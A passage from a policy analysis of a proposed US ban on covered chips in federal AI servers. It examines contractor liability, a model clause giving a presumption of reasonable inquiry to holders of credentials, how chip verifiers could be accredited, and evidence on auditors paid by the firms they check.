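A firm that honestly relied on the board maker's certificate is therefore probably not liable under this law, even without a credential. If the board maker lied, it could itself be liable for causing the firm to submit a false claim.

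A credential would still be good evidence of honesty, but not conclusive, because the Supreme Court held in a 2023 case against the supermarket chain SuperValu that the test is what a defendant actually believed. A purchasing manager's message saying "I bet these are SMIC parts" could outweigh a valid credential.

A bidder certifies that it made a reasonable inquiry and that it will supply no covered chips. A presumption of reasonable inquiry would protect only the first statement. If a covered chip were found, the second statement would still be wrong, and the case would depend on what the firm knew. A presumption that the firm didn't know would add little under Rule 301, since the other side already has to prove knowledge. A presumption that the server contains no covered chips would also add little, because a reliable laboratory report of one would rebut it, and without evidence of one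 there would hardly be a case.

The Act already reduces the penalty for firms that come forward. A court can award double damages instead of triple if the firm gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperates fully. The firm must also come forward before any case about the violation has begun and before it knows of any investigation.

The server firm must inform the officials responsible for investigating false claims, but the 72-hour notice under the proposed chip rule goes to the contracting officer. A firm that sent only that notice, even on time, might not have informed the right officials.

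### Exclusion from federal contracts

An agency can suspend a firm from new federal contracts while it investigates, or debar it for a fixed period, usually no more than three years. Subpart 9.4 of the FAR sets out the causes and procedures for both. For a company that sells mainly to the government, debarment may be worse than a lawsuit.

The official must first establish a cause for debarment, such as a serious breach of contract. The firm must then show that it is responsible enough to keep doing business with the government. A presumption of reasonable inquiry would help the firm here, because the official would have to assume that it had been careful unless there was a reason to conclude otherwise.

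The official would still have discretion. If a firm's credentials had been wrong on four contracts in a row, the official might accept that each inquiry was reasonable but decide that the firm should not be selling servers to the government.

### Breach of contract and the cost of repairs

A firm that promises a server without covered chips breaks its promise if the server contains one. The agency could reject the server, demand a replacement or possibly end the contract. Neither a reasonable inquiry nor an honest mistake is a general defence, so the presumption that The Box Commons proposes would give the firm little protection here.

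A presumption that the server contains no banned chips would help the firm only while nobody could prove otherwise. It would be most useful at purchase, when a contracting officer could accept a credential instead of sending the firm a list of questions. Once a banned chip was found, it would help the firm far more to have a guaranteed period to replace the chip before the agency could end the contract.

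Under Section 5949 in the U.S. Code, contractors can't charge the government for covered chips, "suspect" products, or rework. The statute makes no exception for careful firms, so a presumption about a firm's care or knowledge would not change who pays.

The rule has more effect on contractors that bill the government for their actual costs, for example while developing a new military system, than on those with fixed-price contracts. A firm selling servers at a fixed price would normally pay for repairs itself anyway.

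### Who can grant the protection

The FAR Council has the most freedom to define "reasonable inquiry", because the phrase is the Council's own. It could write into the contract clause that a valid credential creates a presumption of a reasonable inquiry, or even that a firm with such a credential *has* made one. The second version would be stronger, because a firm with a credential would be telling the truth when it certified that it had made a reasonable inquiry, so neither a prosecutor nor a whistleblower could prove that statement false.

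A presumption would need new legal text because the existing right to rely on others' certifications doesn't clearly cover verifiers. The statute lets bidders rely on certifications from "covered entities and subcontractors who supply electronic parts, products, or services", but a verifier supplies none of these. The FAR Council's draft clause lets a firm rely on a certificate from a lower-tier subcontractor, and a verifier isn't one.

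The FAR Council could also amend the debarment procedures and set some of the consequences of a breach, since both are covered by its own rules. But it has to keep the duties that Congress specified, so contractors must still pay for rework and certify that they use no covered chips. The Council also cannot let agencies buy a covered chip just because a verifier approved it.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) can't change the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a private person with evidence of fraud can sue on the government's behalf, usually in return for a share of any money recovered. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A promise in the FAR that credential holders would face no such suits would not bind the whistleblower or the court.

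Judges would probably examine a presumption of compliance closely. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Under the proposed chip rule, if a court strikes down one part, the rest should survive. A court could therefore strike down the presumption but leave the ban in force, and firms that had paid for credentials would lose the protection they expected.

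As a middle option, the Justice Department could announce that it would normally ask courts to dismiss a whistleblower's case when the firm held a valid credential and had received no warning. The U.S. Code already lets the government seek dismissal over the whistleblower's objection, as long as the whistleblower has a chance for a hearing. The policy wouldn't need an act of Congress, but a later attorney general could abandon it, and courts would still review the requests.

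Congress would have to change the law to create lasting protection against false claims suits or any exception to the rule on rework costs. Prosecutors bringing criminal charges for false statements could disregard a presumption in a procurement clause, although a genuine credential would make it harder to prove that the firm had lied.

### What the counterfeit-parts rules offer

The closest existing model in US defence purchasing concerns counterfeit chips. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2012 barred contractors from charging DOD for counterfeit parts or for replacing them. The next year's act added an exception (Federal Register, 2013).

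The exception was very narrow. The 2014 text in the Code of Federal Regulations had three conditions, and a contractor had to meet all of them:

1. DOD had reviewed and approved the contractor's system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits.
2. The government itself had supplied the counterfeit parts.
3. The contractor notified the government within 60 days of becoming aware of them.

Originally, the exception did not protect a contractor that had an excellent system but bought a counterfeit part from a distributor, because the purchase failed the second condition. Congress amended the exception in the defence act for fiscal year 2016, and DOD (2016) changed its rule to match. The second condition now also covers parts that the contractor bought in line with DOD's rules on trustworthy sources. *Meeting the Requirements for the DOD's Counterfeit Electronic Parts Safe Harbor* (Maynard and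 Burd, 2016), by two lawyers at the firm Wiley, describes the amended exception as a three-part test.

DOD's current rule, *Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts*, treats these costs as "unallowable" by default. It lets the contractor recover money after everyone has accepted that the parts are fake, which is when a careful contractor most needs help, but it doesn't presume that the parts are genuine.

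Section 5949's wording on rework costs closely resembles the counterfeit rule's, including the phrase "rework or corrective action". Congress seems to have borrowed the counterfeit rule's prohibition but left out its exception. It could add a matching exception for contractors whose chips a verifier has traced, though DOD's approval of a contractor's system is a stronger safeguard than a certificate from a private company the contractor pays.

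### What Ohio offers

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses an affirmative defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, a business must have and follow a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST.

The business doesn't need a certificate from an outside auditor, but it must prove in court that its programme was good enough. An auditor's report would presumably help. The defence is useful because it still works after a data breach, when a presumption that no breach had occurred would be worthless.

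Ohio limited the defence to tort claims, which are based on a wrong such as negligence rather than a broken contract. A copy of it would do little for the server firm, because the agency's simplest claim is that the firm promised a server without SMIC chips and delivered one with them. A chip version would have to explicitly cover contract claims or false claims. The FAR Council also cannot change the False Claims Act the way Ohio's legislature could change the state's tort law.

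### What the forced-labour law shows

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang, or made by companies on a government list, involve forced labour. To overcome this presumption, an importer must follow the government's guidance, answer all of its questions and show by clear and convincing evidence that there was no forced labour.

An importer can also argue that the presumption never applied, because the goods had no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. In its *Comments to the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for separate guidance on the evidence for this argument, and for a more lenient "reasonableness" standard.

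The same distinction would matter with chip credentials. The firm would have to prove the basic fact, which is that the credential covered the regulators in this server. A claim that the firm ignored a warning would be an attempt to rebut the presumption. A clause that confused the two would leave firms unsure what records to keep.

Congress could in theory reverse the presumption for chips too, so that agencies assumed every server contained covered chips until the seller proved otherwise. The Semiconductor Industry Association, commenting on *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Case 2023-008* in 2024, feared that the FAR Council was considering something like this and argued that it would go far beyond a reasonable inquiry. Verifiers would get more business, but a firm that could trace only 190 of its server's 200 part numbers would still fail to rebut the presumption, and so might nearly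 every competitor.

### A model clause

The following clause stays within what the FAR Council can probably do without Congress. It presumes only that the inquiry was reasonable.

A contract clause could presume that a contractor made a reasonable inquiry into a part if the contractor proves that it held a valid credential for that part when it submitted its offer. A credential would be valid only if an accredited verifier had issued it, it had not expired and the verifier had not suspended it. It would cover only the part numbers and lots that it names. The government could rebut the presumption by proving that the contractor misled the verifier, ignored a reason to doubt the credential, or had reason to know that the verifier was dishonest. The discovery of a covered chip would not rebut the presumption by itself. The clause would not change the ban or the contractor's duties to report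 and replace covered chips, and the government would not hold the lack of a credential against an offeror.

Paragraph (c) goes further than Rule 301 because the government must prove one of the listed facts, not merely produce some evidence of it. The government can probably agree to this as a term of its own contract, but a whistleblower in a false claims case has made no such agreement.

Paragraph (e) is there because, under Section 5949, bidders need not commission independent audits of their suppliers' certificates. If contracting officers began to treat firms without credentials with suspicion, the scheme would not be voluntary in practice.

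### The AI server in four cases

Suppose the server firm bids in January 2028 with a credential that covers regulators with date codes up to week 30 of 2027.

Suppose a distributor mixes some SMIC-made regulators into an approved lot, and neither the firm nor the verifier notices. An agency laboratory later finds one and tells the firm, which reports it to the contracting officer the next day. The presumption survives because nobody at the firm ignored a warning. A false claims suit should fail for lack of knowledge, and debarment is unlikely. But the firm has still delivered a banned chip, so it has to replace the regulators at its own expense. It can try to recover the money from the board maker or the distributor.

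Suppose that in March the regulator's designer issues a correction saying that SMIC made some of the chips from week 20 of 2027. The board maker forwards it to the server firm, where an employee files it without telling anyone. The firm keeps delivering servers and sending invoices. The presumption fails under paragraph (c), although the credential has not expired. Depending on what the employee understood, sending invoices after March might amount to reckless disregard, which would lead to triple damages. The firm has also missed the 72-hour deadline.

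A credential can itself contain a warning, such as a list of ten unverified parts. The firm then has that information and can't later claim that the verifier approved the whole server. Paragraph (a) gives the firm no presumption for those parts, so it would need certificates or other evidence for them.

**An expired credential.** The credential expires in December 2027, a month before the bid, so the firm gets no presumption under paragraph (b). That seems harsh, because the old regulators still come from the same foundry. A better draft might drop the expiry date for lots a verifier has already traced, and keep it only for the verifier's check against the list of banned companies. Either way, the firm can still show without the presumption that its inquiry was reasonable, for example with the board maker's certificate. It would get into serious trouble only if it knowingly told the agency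 that the credential was still valid.

**A fraudulent verifier.** The verifier collected its fee and issued the credential without inspecting anything. If the firm had no reason to suspect this, paragraph (c) lets it keep the presumption for the January bid. Once it learns of the fraud, it can't use the credential for new bids. It also has to decide whether it now has reason to suspect the regulators that were already delivered. If it does, it has 72 hours to report them.

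If a firm chose its verifier because it was known never to reject anyone, the government could rebut the presumption of compliance and might argue that the choice was a form of deliberate ignorance.

The verifier could be liable under the False Claims Act even though it sold nothing to the government, because the Act covers people who knowingly cause others to use a false record that is material to a claim for payment. Triple damages might deter a large, well-insured company, but a small verifier with few assets could close, and the government would recover very little.

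## Who should accredit the verifiers?

The model clause gives a firm the presumption of compliance only if an accredited verifier issued its credential, so someone has to decide which verifiers to accredit. The Box Commons proposes copying FedRAMP, which covers cloud security, and CMMC, which covers defence contractors' cybersecurity. Both have a working system of outside assessors, but DOD suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026.

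### The chain of roles

A verification scheme needs someone to write the standard, which sets how much evidence is enough. The standard might specify whether a reel code and a matching invoice are sufficient for a power regulator chip. The accreditor admits verifiers and suspends those that fall short. The applicant, who could be the chip's designer, the board maker or the server firm, gives the verifier evidence and pays the fee.

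The government doesn't have to fill any of these roles, but only it can give the credential legal effect. One organisation can fill two of them, but this sometimes causes problems. For example, an accreditor that also sold credentials would be deciding whether to admit its own competitors.

International standards already cover how most of these organisations should behave:

- **ISO/IEC 17011** is for accreditors. They must be competent and impartial, and they can't do the kind of work that they accredit others to do. Accreditors from different countries also assess one another, so that a certificate from a Taiwanese verifier can count in the United States.
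- **ISO/IEC 17065** is for bodies that certify products. They can't design or make the product or advise the company that does, and whoever decides on the certificate must not have done the evaluation.
- **ISO/IEC 17020** is for inspection bodies, which examine particular items, plants or processes. ISO (2026) summarises its subject as "competence, impartiality and consistent operation".

A credential for a traced lot of voltage regulators looks most like an inspection, because the lot won't change after the verifier examines it. A credential for a product still in production looks more like certification, since the verifier has to keep checking whether the chips come from a new foundry. A laboratory that opens chips would come under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025.

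The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, changed in March 2026. The new edition has stronger rules on impartiality, according to ANSI's *2026 Revision of ISO/IEC 17020*, and replaces three classes of independence with two, "Type A" and "Type non-A", according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026* from NATA, the Australian accreditor. Type A has traditionally meant an inspector with no ties to the parties, and a chip scheme should probably require it. Inspection bodies worldwide have three years to switch, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* from UKAS, the British accreditor. CMMC's regulations still name the 2012 edition, but anyone drafting a chip rule now should name the new one.

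None of these standards includes a method for tracing a chip. A verifier could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 17020 while correctly following a tracing standard that doesn't require it to identify who fabricated the voltage regulator.

### FedRAMP and its presumption of adequacy

FedRAMP is meant to spare cloud companies a separate security review at every agency. The company hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against a set of security controls, and any agency can then reuse the evidence. FedRAMP has relied on A2LA, an existing private accreditor, to check assessors against ISO/IEC 17020 and some extra FedRAMP requirements. The FedRAMP Board sets the security requirements, which under the U.S. Code must be consistent with NIST's standards.

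Congress wrote FedRAMP into law on 23 December 2022, in the same defence act as the chip ban. The assessment and materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" for an agency's own authorisation, according to Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023).

Before an agency starts a review, it must check whether the service already has a FedRAMP authorisation and reuse the existing assessment as far as practicable, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023). If the agency head finds the materials missing or mostly inadequate, the agency must record why. It must also send a copy of its own authorisation to the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. But the agency still makes the decision. It remains bound by general federal security law and can add requirements if it has a clear need, according to PolicyRisk's summary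 of the statute.

FedRAMP's presumption mainly concerns paperwork that passes between agencies. It doesn't presume that the cloud service is secure, and it gives the cloud company no defence if the assessment is wrong. The Box Commons proposes a presumption about the seller's conduct, so FedRAMP is a weaker precedent for it than the shared word "presumption" suggests. FedRAMP is a better model for a narrower rule under which every contracting officer would accept the same credential for the AI server.

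The presumption may not last, either. The text of the Act published by FedRAMP repeals these provisions five years after enactment, on 23 December 2027, the day the chip ban takes effect. Unless Congress extends them, the statutory model would expire just as chip credentials became useful.

In July 2024 the White House budget office replaced the original FedRAMP programme with what FedRAMP calls "effectively" a new one under the same name. In 2025 FedRAMP began another redesign, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions. CMMC's accreditor, The Cyber AB (2026), complains that the coexisting versions confuse contractors who need to know whether their cloud provider's authorisation is valid.

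### CMMC and its private accreditor

CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect the sensitive information they handle for DOD, as they were already required to do. In 2019 DOD's inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently follow the existing rules, and Congress ordered a new framework, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). DOD set up CMMC in 2020. Under the version it settled on in 2024, contractors with less sensitive data assess themselves. Those with sensitive defence data were to hire an outside assessor every three years, and DOD staff were to assess the most critical cases.

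DOD gave the accreditor's role to a new non-profit, now called The Cyber AB, under an unpaid contract. Several of its board members also worked as cybersecurity consultants, and critics said early on that this gave them an unfair chance to profit from the programme, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021).

The current rules, in the eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*, are much stricter. Directors and staff must disclose conflicts to DOD in writing, and those who leave must stay out of CMMC work for a year. Assessors can't assess a company they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years. The accreditor must also show DOD its plans for raising revenue, which matters because it depends on fees.

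The eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires background investigations for assessor firms' staff and a government review of each firm for foreign ownership or influence. Each firm must also pass a security assessment by DOD assessors, hear appeals and normally keep its records for six years. A chip scheme could borrow most of these rules, especially the foreign ownership review, because a verifier secretly controlled by SMIC would be worse than having no verifier.

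The DoD Inspector General (2025) examined 11 assessor firms and found that The Cyber AB had not properly completed at least one check for each. It had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that their quality control leads were certified. These are failures of record-keeping and checking, and the audit doesn't show that the firms' assessments were wrong. The system is strong on paper, but these failures suggest that the accreditor itself needs oversight.

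International recognition has also come slowly. The rules give The Cyber AB 24 months from DOD's approval to comply fully with ISO/IEC 17011 and pass an assessment by its foreign peers. Until then it can "authorise" assessors without accrediting them. In 2026, six years after The Cyber AB was founded, its *General Accreditation* still described the body as "in the process of pursuing recognition".

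### Too few assessors, then too little work

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessor firms, according to GAO. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, put the number at 103 in June 2026 and said roughly 80,000 organisations needed an assessment. By August there were over 110 firms with more than 1,100 certified assessors. The firms had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025.

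If all 80,000 organisations needed a new assessment every three years, each of 110 firms would have to complete about 240 a year, or roughly one every working day. GAO found that DOD had not documented what it would do if private firms couldn't meet the demand. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

Most of the compulsory demand then disappeared on 13 July 2026, when DOD, now calling itself the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments widespread from 10 November. Only self-assessments and some government-led assessments continue, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. While the suspension lasts, contracting officers must also remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and calls for bids, the law firm Troutman explains in *Years in the Making, Suspended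 in a Day* (2026).

The main complaint was the burden on small firms. DOD had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. DOD's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause and some degree of reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

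The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has already failed and that nothing can replace outside verification. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it also admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It warns that assessors may not survive another long wait for new rules.

A chip scheme should need fewer verifiers than CMMC, because every contractor has a different computer network but many products use the same chip. DOD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time, but that objection is weaker for a credential tied to a production lot. The political risk is harder to avoid. Firms that train chip verifiers for December 2027 would depend on a rule that officials could suspend in a day, and demand would be less certain under a voluntary scheme than it was under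 CMMC.

### Did both schemes begin as voluntary?

The Box Commons was mostly wrong when it told the FAR Council that neither FedRAMP nor CMMC "was mandated in initial rulemaking" and that both evolved from voluntary frameworks.

Before the 2022 Act, FedRAMP was based on a 2011 memorandum from the White House budget office, according to Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Authorization Act*. The memorandum instructed agencies to use FedRAMP when they authorised cloud services. Participation was voluntary for cloud companies only in that they could choose not to sell to the government.

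CMMC was designed to be compulsory. Congress ordered DOD to create the framework, and DOD's first rule, an interim one from September 2020, already provided for contracts that would require a certificate. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, does call the time before November 2025 the programme's "voluntary phase", because contractors could seek certification before contracts generally required it. But those early volunteers expected a mandate, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many firms would pay for a credential that would stay optional.

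The claim may also hurt the proposal. The Box Commons presents the move from voluntary to required as a natural progression, so a chip company could reasonably conclude that the optional credential is the first step towards a compulsory one.

### DOD's trusted chip suppliers

DOD also has a scheme for chips themselves. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a DOD engineering centre, accredits designers, foundries, packaging plants and other companies as trusted suppliers, mainly for custom chips in military systems. A trusted supplier must account for the chips at every step, guard against tampering and protect designs from being copied. Its facilities and staff generally need security clearances.

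DOD sets the requirements, inspects the supplier and often buys the chips, so the inspector clearly serves DOD's interests and there is no independent verifier. The accreditation covers a company's facility and the work it does there, not a particular server. It is strong evidence of provenance for an American custom chip that stays with trusted suppliers from design to testing, but a cheap commercial voltage regulator will almost never have that history.

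Expanding the scheme to cover ordinary electronics would be slow and expensive, and many foreign factories couldn't or wouldn't meet its security requirements. It would still be useful for a chip verifier to accept DOD's accreditation as evidence for the steps it covers, so that the supplier doesn't pay to have them checked twice.

### The Administrative Conference's test list

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises other federal agencies on procedure, published a checklist for this kind of decision in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). The checklist covers regulation, not government purchasing, but most of its questions also apply to chips.

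ACUS tells agencies to compare third-party verification with direct government checks, including the cost to small businesses and the agency's ability to supervise. For chips, the comparison heavily favors outside verifiers because the FAR Council plans no routine checks. Outside verifiers can also work in several countries, which suits a chip that one company fabricates in Taiwan and another packages in Malaysia.

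**Will enough firms take part?** Before offering voluntary third-party verification, an agency should find out whether firms have enough reason to choose it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests two incentives: waiving a government fee, or letting one assessment satisfy several jurisdictions. Firms that self-certify pay no government fee, so only the second incentive is available here.

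A scheme could match its rigour to the risk, accepting purchase records for an office printer but requiring laboratory samples for a server in a critical system. ACUS also suggests making firms change verifiers after a set number of assessments.

**Can the public see how it works?** Public disclosure is awkward because chip companies would use a verifier partly to keep secrets. The accreditor could still publish the names of verifiers, the number of refusals and any suspensions without identifying any foundry. ACUS warns that confidentiality rules in existing standards may hinder disclosure, so a chip scheme should expressly require verifiers to open their files to federal investigators. The tracing standard should also be free to read, so that small suppliers don't have to buy a document to learn what the law presumes. ISO/IEC 17020, for example, costs 155 Swiss francs.

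ACUS recommends that the agency audit a sample of assessments, or buy products off the shelf and test them, and that it be able to suspend or remove bad verifiers. For chips, the agency would need a budget to open some that already have a credential. Whether such supervision keeps verifiers honest when their clients pay them is a separate question.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Threat intelligence | Acceptance abroad | Capacity | Legal power to delegate |
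|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Strong on foundries | Mixed, since it also subsidises chip makers | Good | Weak in China | Would need new staff | Strongest, given its role in Section 5949 |
| DOD | Strong on military chips | Good | Best | Weak outside allied countries | Small trusted-supplier scheme | Good for its own contracts |
| NIST | Strong on standards and testing | Good | Limited | Good | Some, from accrediting laboratories | Can advise and coordinate, but the FAR must give the result effect |
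| Existing private accreditors | Strong on accreditation, weak on chips | Good | None | Best | Best | None until a rule recognises them |
| New non-profit | Depends on whom it hires | Depends on its board and funding | None at first | None at first | Slow to build | None until a rule recognises it |
| Industry consortium | Best on chips | Weak | Limited | Good among members | Fair | None until a rule recognises it |

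The ratings are judgements, and the last column needs explaining. According to ACUS, agencies let assessors do technical work and rely on the results, but generally cannot or do not give them regulatory authority. The FAR Council could therefore recognise credentials from verifiers that a named body had accredited, and the contracting officer would still decide whether to buy the server.

Commerce has the clearest claim to run the scheme. Section 5949 already requires it to set up a traceability initiative, although in 2024 SIA was still asking about the initiative's status. Commerce also helps decide which companies are added to the ban, which is a good reason to involve it. But a supplier may hesitate to show its records to a verifier who answers to the department that enforces export controls.

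A new non-profit would be the worst choice for December 2027. The Cyber AB had DOD's backing and a captive market, and it still took years to build up a pool of assessors. Existing accreditors already have staff, appeals procedures and foreign partners. ACUS similarly thinks that, for assessments overseas, agencies may do better to recognise accreditors that follow international standards than to accredit everyone themselves. Existing accreditors don't know chips, but they could hire people who do, as they have for other technical fields.

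The list of banned companies is public, so secret intelligence would mainly help to expose a front company or an undisclosed affiliate. Commerce or DOD could warn the accreditor to re-examine a supplier without explaining why. Most verifiers then wouldn't need the background investigations that CMMC requires, which take several months and have slowed the supply of assessors, according to The Cyber AB.

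It would probably be most practical to split the work. NIST would approve the tracing standard and recognise existing private accreditors, Commerce would pass on warnings and pay for spot checks, and the FAR Council would write the result into the contract clause. DOD could add requirements for critical systems. CMMC allows only one accreditor at a time, which stops assessors from choosing a lenient one but leaves no replacement if it fails. Two accreditors would be safer, provided that a verifier suspended by one couldn't move to the other.

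### Should the standard's author sell credentials?

The Box Commons doesn't say in its comment whether it would issue credentials under the standards it is writing. If it issued them for a fee, it would have a reason to write an easy standard that attracts customers, or a peculiar one that only its own staff can apply. It would also be judging complaints about a standard that it wrote and profits from.

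The counterargument is that few people know how to trace chips, and those who write the standard may be the best at applying it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) wrote American safety standards for electrical goods and tested products against them for more than a century. That arrangement became easier to defend because the federal workplace safety agency also recognises rival laboratories, which can test to UL's standards. UL has since split its standards work and testing business into separate organisations.

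CMMC has moved in the same direction. NIST wrote the security requirements, The Cyber AB accredits the assessor firms, and the firms do the assessments. A subsidiary of The Cyber AB used to train and certify individual assessors, but in December 2025 The Cyber AB announced that it was handing that work to ISACA, a separate professional association.

A total ban on combining the roles might leave a new chip scheme with nobody to start it. It would be enough to require the standard's author to publish it free of charge, let any accredited verifier use it on equal terms and stay out of accreditation. Changes to the standard should also need approval from a body that doesn't sell credentials, such as NIST. If The Box Commons doesn't want to accept those conditions, it could still write the standard and leave the selling to others.

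## Can verifiers paid by the firms they check be trusted?

The server firm that wants a credential chooses the verifier and pays the fee. If the firm gets the credential, it gains a presumption of compliance and perhaps a federal contract, and the verifier can expect more work next year. If the verifier refuses, both lose money. The agency buying the server needs an honest answer but has no say in the arrangement.

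Accreditation rules can forbid verifiers from advising their clients or owning shares in them, but they usually still let clients hire and pay their verifiers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. They also ran an experiment to test the effects of changing this arrangement.

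### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme that the experiment covered, each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000.

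The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
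- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot. The colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, but few of the true readings were. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

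The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring firms that were more honest. Some cheating continued, since a suspicious number of readings were still just under the limit.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). That figure is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think those plants did so because the regulator rarely closed a plant or disconnected its power unless it was far over the limit.

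A chip verifier's refusal would similarly matter only if it had consequences. The server firm could still self-certify without a credential, but the refusal would give it a reason to doubt its supplier's certificate.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might collude with the auditors.

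### What supplier audits find

Chip verifiers would spend much of their time reading records and visiting factories, as social auditors do when they check suppliers for child labour, unpaid wages or blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analyses 16,795 such audits that one large company conducted between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the customer did. They recorded 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams and teams that included women recorded more violations.

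The 8 per cent difference is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, though without back-checks nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed. Customers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably couldn't choose a lenient auditor. If so, letting a firm choose its verifier may do more harm than letting it pay for the verification.

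Audits can also improve conduct. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, found that recorded violations fell by an average of 22 per cent from one audit to the next. The drop was larger in countries with a freer press and more campaign groups, and after audits announced in advance. Well-trained auditors helped most when the audit was announced. The researchers think advance notice signals trust and makes factories more willing to learn, but some factories may have become better at hiding violations.

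Cooperation matters less when verifying chip provenance than in a safety audit, where the aim is partly to get the foundry to fix problems such as a blocked fire exit. Who fabricated last year's power regulators can't be changed, so a verifier mainly needs to find out what happened, which favours surprise visits.

Some critics think better auditors would not solve the problem. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, argue that audits mostly protect the big brands that commission them. They surveyed suppliers at a Chinese trade fair and interviewed auditors and their corporate clients. The brands decided how far down the supply chain an audit went, and many stopped at the first tier. One interviewee, who ran a campaign group, said some auditors "will find nothing if you pay them to go and find nothing". Some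 suppliers also kept two sets of books or moved work to hidden factories.

These interviews can't show how common such practices are, but the criticism about scope applies to chips too. A server firm could pay for a credential that covers only the accelerators, where a banned chip is unlikely, and advertise the whole server as verified. The firm would also be better protected than a brand is, because the law would presume it had complied. The standard should therefore specify which parts a verifier examines, and the client shouldn't be able to narrow the list.

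### How a certifier missed the fake implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from one of the private bodies that governments had authorised to assess medical devices. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the gel before the auditors arrived. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then as many as 400,000 women in up to 65 countries had received PIP implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants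 in recent French Court ruling* (2021).

The evidence was in PIP's purchase records. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't falsify the entries for the approved gel. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel and still made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that year. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), agreed that the mismatch should have prompted a surprise visit and that a question to the gel's supplier would have confirmed the problem.

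The courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A court in Toulon ruled against it in November 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

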